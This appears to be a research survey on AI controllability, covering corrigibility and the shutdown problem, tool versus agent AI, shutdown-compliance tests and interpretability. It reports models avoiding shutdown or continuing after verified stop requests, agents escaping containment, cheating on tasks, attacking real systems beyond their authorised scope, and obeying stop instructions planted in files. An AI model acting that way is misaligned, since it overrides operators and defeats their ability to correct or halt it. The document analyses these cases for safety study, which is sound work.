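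In these cases the model already has the ability, and interpretability would let people use it. Understanding the model could also improve the ability itself by helping developers find and fix faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that they needed the tools. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

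Amodei hopes that Anthropic can gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. He also describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which suggests that models have become more capable without people first understanding them better. In 2025 he was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worried that this might be too late.

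Control can be valuable even when a model has no faults. Drexler calls effective human oversight a source of value in design work. For example, a town that commissions a bridge may realize only after seeing the first drawings that it cares more about the view than the width of the road. A system that accepts this change will design a better bridge for the town than a more intelligent system that keeps to the original brief.

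LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes the stronger claim that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in Scientist AI. To deceive people about a dangerous plan, the predictor would have to give wrong probabilities on many related questions. Training it to be more accurate would therefore make such deception harder. The argument applies to a system that only predicts. Greater accuracy doesn't make an agent with its own goals safer, because the agent can use that accuracy to pursue them.

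### Competition from agents

Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of "tool AI" in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. It calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. The essayist Gwern, who quotes Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

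The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time each trade takes, speeding up the trading program's calculations can't more than double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human at first helped a great deal. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

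Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor fast work without approving every step. A trading firm can let software choose each trade while its managers set the risk limits every morning. He sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions like those. Scientist AI could also check an agent's actions faster than a person could, although the check would take some time. Aguirre relies on law to stop companies from gaining an advantage by removing the controls, which would eventually require international agreement. Meanwhile, the market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because their customers want it.

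Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. For example, a medical trial that moves patients towards the more promising treatments as results come in can often identify the best one with fewer patients than a trial with fixed groups. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This proof has the same form as Dolgikh's inequality and a similar weakness, because developers cannot in practice choose the best possible agent. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help.

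Many of the "actions" in the essay also take place inside the computation. For example, a network can learn to concentrate on the most relevant part of an image, which a tool can do without power over the outside world. A tool can also choose informative experiments and leave people to carry them out, as Scientist AI would. This adds little delay when each experiment takes a month in a laboratory, but a programmer's assistant that had to ask before every test run would be very slow. Letting it run tests on an isolated copy of the software would remove most of the delay.

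### Planning inside a predictor

A system that only predicts may still have to plan. To forecast what a good general will do, it has to work out which strategies are likely to succeed. Gwern warns that a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain planning processes, which might discover dangerous subgoals and act on them. He thought this was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

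*Tools want to become agents* describes a further difficulty with asking a tool AI for plans. Suppose a user asks for the most effective plan that her resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan might be to let it act on its own. If she followed that plan, she would have created an agent, even though the tool had only answered her question.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict an agent without becoming one, as a detective can work out a thief's plan without stealing anything. Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, so it could not use one to pursue a plan of its own. People could also ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer, so that the system could not choose an answer for its effects. A theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without it, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times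 less likely under the prior. Planning to deceive would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

That last argument is weaker if the system already contains a good planner for predicting people, because a hidden agenda might then need only a few extra bits to give the planner a new goal. In addition, the length penalty applies to the theories, but a hidden agenda might arise in the neural network that approximates their predictions. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

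### Subgoals that nobody specified

Open-ended work requires a system to set subgoals, and its operators cannot list them all in advance. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes more serious incidents from the preceding months. Agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

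Bengio treats these incidents as a reason to change how developers build AI. In his team's view, systems pick up unintended goals from imitating people and from rewards for the results of their outputs. Scientist AI would avoid both. Any subgoals would appear in program code, which people and the predictor could examine before the system acted. Drexler would divide the work into limited tasks and have people choose between them.

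Both replies work best when someone can judge each step on its own. Renting a server, copying a database and creating an email account may each be harmless, but together they could be preparation for an attack. The predictor could miss the pattern if its data contained too little information about that kind of attack. Checking longer sequences would help, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences, so the system could check only those it was seriously considering. That may be enough for many tasks, but the safety theorem for Scientist AI does not extend to agents that work this way.

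## Whether a capable agent will accept correction

Bengio and Drexler would reduce the danger from agents by relying instead on predictors or services with limited tasks, but companies are building agents anyway. How easily people can correct those agents depends partly on whether the agents cooperate. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible agent to accept correction or shutdown and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must stay correctable as it changes itself or builds other agents.

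### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival. The hospital's agent, for example, could not shorten waiting times once it was switched off. Suppose a robot scores one point for each parcel it delivers, and it has delivered 40 of 100 when its operator reaches for the off switch. Its final score will be 40 if the operator succeeds, but it can still reach 100 if it blocks the switch. A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected score will block the switch unless it expects to finish with fewer than 40 points that way.

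The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. If the operator wants to reprogram the robot to sort parcels, the robot will compare the two futures by the number of deliveries, and the one in which it sorts parcels will score badly. The robot may fully understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, as Soares and colleagues point out, but that knowledge does not change how it scores the outcomes.

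A simple robot would never think of blocking its off switch, so programmers can easily make it stop. Soares and colleagues expect trouble only when an agent is intelligent enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, talking its programmers out of using it, or building other agents that lack it. On this account, greater ability lets an agent act on the reason to resist shutdown that its goal gives it.

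Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying switched on helps a delivery robot deliver parcels, but if the robot also cares about its operator's wishes, resisting shutdown would go against those wishes. The argument that the robot will resist shutdown therefore needs a further assumption about how much weight each goal has. This objection is correct, and the question becomes whether developers can reliably give an agent the right goals with the right weights.

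### Why simple repairs fail

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking its off switch would still have a reason to influence its programmers, so it would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would fix the coil.

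Another fix is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task. If shutting down earns 3, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button, and if it earns 30, the agent has an incentive to make them press it, perhaps by frightening them. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the number of points the agent expects from its task changes.

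Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the value of the task, U_S the value of shutting down properly, and a the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. The version that Soares and colleagues examine gives the agent

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a], and E stands for the expected value. The correction f(a) raises or lowers the value of the shutdown outcome until it matches what the agent could expect from carrying on. The agent will therefore sacrifice none of its task to change the chance that somebody presses the button, and if somebody does, it shuts down.

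Soares and colleagues found two faults in this. First, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown arrangements working. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site would not spend an extra minute making the machines obey the button, because f(a) compensates it for any harm the runaway machines would do after a shutdown.

Second, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, which gives it a reason to have the button pressed whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10. Since f(a) makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, the agent builds the arm. A more powerful agent might commit itself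 to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

They thought a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder, because it comes from asking the agent to maximise its task and also keep its off switch working. Maintaining the switch takes time and computing power, which an agent built only to maximise its task will not use for that purpose. The designers have to decide how much the agent should devote to the switch, and any amount reduces its performance on the task.

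### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act on its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would approve the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by waiting for her decision.

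Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Each mistake, whether stopping a good plan or approving a bad one, lowers the value of the outcome by 10, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 0.05. More generally, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good will defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability it gives to the plan being bad.

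A system defers less as it comes to know more than its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. An adult supervising a vastly more capable system might be in the toddler's position. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the machine have different information. Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth consulting in that case, because she lacks information that the machine has.

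When the robot's confidence is justified, the human gains if it acts without deferring. With a 95% chance that the plan is good and a human who errs 10% of the time, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 8.5. If the robot is overconfident and the true chance is 60%, acting yields only 2, while deferring would have yielded 5. The robot still acts, because it still believes the chance is 95%. Its overconfidence therefore leaves it with the least reason to accept being switched off in the case where people most want an off switch.

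Uncertainty also has to be about the right question. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might study which drugs work best, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Designers could make a robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the extra doubt strengthens the robot's reason to defer but lowers the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more options. Within their model, this is a frontier trade-off. It arises because uncertainty is the robot's only reason to defer, so it need not apply to an agent that also values obeying.

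### Corrigibility and effective planning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, believe that the difficulty comes from planning itself rather than from any particular formula. Planning well means finding ways around obstacles. A robot that can get its parcels past a closed road can use the same skill to get past an operator who wants to switch it off. To make the robot corrigible, its designers need it to treat the operator differently from other obstacles, and to keep doing so as it gets better at planning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to reasoning that chooses actions by their consequences. He adds that some lines of thought leading away from corrigibility may appear only at high levels of intelligence, so tests on weaker systems could miss them.

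The argument is strongest for an agent that cares only about results, but an agent can also care about how it gets them. A builder can plan well and still stop work when the client tells her to, because she prefers an unfinished house to one finished against the client's wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a machine with such a preference might look for ways to satisfy it only technically, as with the penalties for deception. Their argument gives a reason to expect corrigibility to be fragile, but it doesn't prove that no capable agent can have it.

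### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that the difficulty extends to a wider class of agents than the utility maximisers of the 2015 paper. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

By the first theorem, an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome without it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome with it. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and does not see interfering with the button as bad in itself.

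The second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long and yields between 0 and 5 facts, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it finds a short run with 3 facts exactly as good as a long run with 2. If its preferences are consistent, it must think the short run better than a long run with 1 fact and worse than a long run with 3. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

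Under the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control its shutdown button. An agent that plans ahead should be willing to give up 50 facts today to get 101 tomorrow. If someone will otherwise switch it off tomorrow, the same agent would give up today's 50 facts to prevent that and collect the 101.

Designers could avoid these results by building an agent that has few preferences or hardly looks ahead, but it would be much less useful. They could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because an agent could interfere in so many ways, such as hiding its behaviour, making promises or enlisting other agents. Even if designers trained against every method they had thought of, they could not tell whether the agent had learned a general rule or a list of specific ones. They also could not tell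 whether its dislike was strong enough to outweigh an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on the pavement but drops it when he tells it to. A request to stop can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but he thinks much more is needed to show that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His reply is less reassuring about an agent that acts before anyone asks it to stop, for example by reporting only good news so that nobody thinks of asking.

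Another kind of theorem counts possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping two of its rewards gives a goal that favours carrying on. If carrying on can lead to enough different situations, goals that favour it greatly outnumber those that favour shutdown. Thorstad answers that the count matters only if training is equally likely to produce every goal that fits the training data. Models generalise better than that, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. How an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of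 how it will act with the values it has.

### Agents that do not compare long and short runs

Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, since people sometimes can't. Someone torn between careers in law and music will probably still be torn if the law firm offers an extra £10 a year, whereas the £10 would have settled it if she had thought the two careers exactly equal. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap. If an agent had such gaps between all short runs and all long runs, but still preferred more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, it could do its work without having any preference about the button.

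In experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid. An agent can lengthen the game by stepping on a particular square. The training reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing games of the same length, which teaches it to vary the length at random. The researchers scored each agent for neutrality, which is highest when every length is equally likely, and for usefulness, which is the share of available coins it collects for a given game length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

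According to Thorstad, an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still collect much less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 3 in a long one. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets 3. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and gets 2 on average, but it still scores 100% for usefulness. If the long game offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. It can lose up to half of the coins when there are two possible lengths, and up to nine-tenths when there are ten. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for solving a problem that he doubts is serious.

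A defender of the proposal could answer that the neutral agent gives up only what it would have gained by prolonging its own run, which is the behaviour the training is meant to remove. An operator who wants a longer run can leave the agent on. That works when people control how long the agent runs, but less well for a robot that has to recharge its battery to finish a job. Recharging also prolongs the robot's run, and its owner would not want it to choose at random whether to recharge.

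*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the agent's task. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outrank any amount of another, so no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring the command.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

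Max Harms proposed in 2024 that developers give an agent no goal except corrigibility. Such an agent would fetch coffee because its overseers wanted coffee, and if they told it to stop, it would have no other goal that stopping could frustrate. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would help its overseers find and correct its remaining faults. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests ways to train a corrigible agent. Developers could reward agents in simulated environments according to a formal measure of corrigibility, collect human feedback on whether a model defers to people and increases their power to act, and have testers try to provoke it into resisting correction.

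A model rewarded for deference might learn to satisfy the measure used to set the reward instead of learning to defer. Human raters might mistake flattery for deference, for example. It is also hard to define the line between helping an overseer decide and manipulating her. Soares and colleagues noted a different danger, that an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that people could switch it off.

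Even if the training succeeded, the agent would have no moral objections of its own. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which favours training powerful systems to be corrigible, warns that whoever may update an AI's goal could make it serve limited private interests instead of society. It recommends care over who may make updates and which ones they may make, possibly with regulation or oversight bodies. Harms's design makes the agent more controllable by relying on the people in charge, rather than the agent, for ethical constraint.

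*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI a different single goal, to be shut down. If such a system found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off, and the shutdown would alert people to what it could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, possibly by doing harm. The proposal's defenders argue that this problem is not so serious.

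### Tests of whether models stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad summarises. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the avoidance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

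It is unclear how much of this was resistance. The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown mattered. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models no longer avoided shutdown at all once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them. That is good advice for routine use, but in an emergency people may not have time to word a request carefully.

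In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed a different ambiguity, that an agent may not know who sent the request. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks, and let the agent check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. They tested seven models with six wordings at ten points in each recording, 63,000 times in all. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

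They also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and planted requests to stop in files or query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Anyone might have written those requests, so a robust agent should ignore them. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
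| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check an instruction's source, the models that usually obeyed their operators also tended to obey planted text, so controllability conflicted with robustness. Adding the check without changing the models reduced the failures for six of the seven, in some cases dramatically, so much of the conflict came from the method.

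Some failures remained. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Agents often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a budget warning that included an instruction to stop, but took it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but they resemble the parcel robot's reasoning.

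Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents comply after they receive a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also used goals that people had assigned, so they show little about an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training. A model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual. Two other models, acting as judges, easily identified the benchmark recordings as evaluations but were less confident about the developers' sessions.

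### Agents that exceeded their authority

An agent can obey every order to stop and still do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An off switch was of little use during the attack because the people who could have used it did not know they needed to.

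Anthropic was also affected. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations the company had set up wrongly. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training in September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

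Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that poor controllability can stop a developer from releasing a model, but not that a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra has to be hard to control, since OpenAI might fix the fault with further training and lose little ability.

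### Ability or training

Resistance to correction does not seem to simply grow with ability. The most capable models did worst in the Palisade experiment, but not after the instructions changed. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, when the signature check was available, the worst results on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, from two of the leading laboratories, almost always stopped. Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23% when the check was missing, although its abilities had not changed.

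A test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests the opposite. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were switched off for the test. But these figures count completed attacks, so the more skilful model would have had a higher rate even if both had tried equally often.

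Training plausibly explains many of the failures, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks and an agent rarely earns that reward by stopping halfway. Developers could include more interruptions in training and reward the agent for accepting them. Yudkowsky would expect this to work until a model became capable enough to find reasons for resisting that had never come up in training. These comparisons can't separate the effects of ability and training, because none of them gave the same shutdown tests to models of very different ability that had been trained in the same way.

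## Whether a capable model has to be opaque

Researchers mostly can't yet read what happens inside an agent, so when one ignores a request to stop, they have to guess why from its behaviour. Some authors think capable agents have to be opaque, because a system that can do enough different things must be too complicated for people to understand.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a powerful predictor has to be complex. In his setup, a program writes out an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. The predictor has learned the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. As in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

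The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. The proof uses the same trick as the program G. For any predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints a different digit from the one it predicts, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so its sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, a predictor of 500 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 600 bits.

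Legg concludes that no practical method of prediction can be both elegant and highly general. He extends this to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. He also proves that, for any consistent system of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. He puts that level at around 1,000 bits, roughly the information in one text message. He therefore expects the development of very general predictors to depend mainly on experiment.

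A predictor can be complex in this sense and still be easy to understand, as Legg's own design for a powerful predictor shows. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts whatever that program prints next. The designer has to supply the number of programs that go on printing forever, which the predictor uses to determine when to stop waiting for the others. For n = 1,000 this count can have about 300 digits, and it makes up nearly all of the predictor's complexity. Nobody could explain why the count has the value it does, but a reader doesn't need that explanation to follow how the predictor uses it.

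The theorem also concerns an extreme kind of generality. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated the beginning. The sequences that require a complex predictor are ones whose digits soon take too long for anyone to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program prints the nth digit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. For the hundredth digit, that limit is already about 10³⁰ steps.

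That short predictor would be too slow to use, because it tries out an astronomical number of programs before each guess. Legg notes that a similar theorem holds when complexity includes computing time as well as length. Speed is probably a better reason to expect capable models to be large. A language model can answer in seconds because it has stored so much of what it learned, and nobody can read all of its billions of weights. But people can answer specific questions about a system that is too large to understand as a whole, as when a city resident finds out why her bus is late.

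### Explanations too large to grasp

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A full account of the computation is too long to follow, and a summary that people can follow leaves something out. For example, a bank might reject a loan applicant using a model that weighs 10,000 facts about her. The bank can tell her that her debts were too high, but if small changes in the other facts would have reversed the decision, that is only a small part of the reason.

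An explanation that is too big to follow is a different problem from a correct answer that has no proof. Engineers already deal with such explanations. None of them could follow every step by which a phone displays a photograph, but they understand phones by describing them at several levels and looking closely at one part when it goes wrong. Similarly, an overseer usually has a particular question about a model, such as whether an applicant's postcode affected a decision, and she can test that by changing the postcode and running the model again. Yampolskiy's argument shows that complete accuracy and comprehensibility can be incompatible, but an overseer often doesn't need complete accuracy.

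Understanding a network in this way requires it to have parts that people can recognise, and the history of AI gives some reason to doubt that it will. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power beat all others by a large margin. Researchers like to build in what they know about a subject, which helps until computers become faster and a general method does better. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

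If he is right, making a system readable by forcing it to use concepts that people chose also makes it less capable. But his evidence concerns what designers build into a system, and a system can also learn human concepts on its own because they are useful. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, represented many concepts that human players use.

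### The chart of accuracy against interpretability

The belief that accuracy and interpretability conflict is older than language models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest takes a vote among many trees, each grown with some randomness. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

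He supported the grades for prediction with measurements. On a dataset of printed letters, a forest misclassified 3.4% and a single tree 12.4%. But the tree was almost as good on medical records used to predict diabetes, with an error rate of 25.3% compared with the forest's 24.2%.

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, an observation his successors used to argue the opposite case. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. His example was a formula that uses 5 of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and several of the resulting formulas may predict almost equally well while implying that different variables matter.

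The best-known illustration of the trade-off is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. David Gunning and David Aha included it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (2019). It plots several kinds of model by performance and explainability, with deep learning as the best performer and the hardest to explain, and decision trees at the opposite end on both measures.

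The chart does not plot measurements. Its axes have no units, and it cites no dataset or method for scoring explainability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called an earlier version fictional in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She added that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would not be fair.

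Rudin claims that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 items of information. Rudin and her colleagues used Florida records to produce a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

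Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr offered an explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). If a very large share of the possible models fit a dataset almost equally well, some simple ones are likely to be among them. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), by an overlapping team, links this to chance in the outcomes being predicted. For example, whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no record contains, so a complicated model can gain little accuracy and may fit coincidences instead of real patterns. Rui Xin and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that lists every small decision tree whose score is close to the best, so people can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

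These results cover noisy data in tables, which includes much of the data used in criminal justice, lending and medicine. They don't carry over easily to photographs, sound or text. A single pixel means little, and chance plays almost no part in whether a clear photograph shows a cat, so making a model more complicated can keep improving its accuracy. Breiman's tree had its worst relative results on this kind of data. Rudin and colleagues have built an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, although it still needs a neural network to compute the similarity. Nobody has found a short list of rules for holding a conversation, so a readable language model would still have to be large.

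### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Researchers might try to understand a language model by studying its neurons, the units in each layer, but the same neuron may respond to French text, prices and computer code. One proposed cause is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons.

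Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, and three features to represent. It can use these patterns, which point in directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)  Price = (−0.5, 0.87)  Code = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. If the text is French with no price or code, the activity is (1, 0) and the scores are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. The network treats negative scores as zero, so it detects only French. If the text is French and contains a price, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for price and −1 for code. The network detects both features that are present, but at half strength. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and it detects nothing.

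The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000, and the network has room for a third feature. A network with thousands of neurons gains much more, because the number of directions that barely interfere with each other grows very quickly with the number of neurons. But a researcher who looks only at the first neuron sees −0.5 for both prices and code and can't tell them apart.

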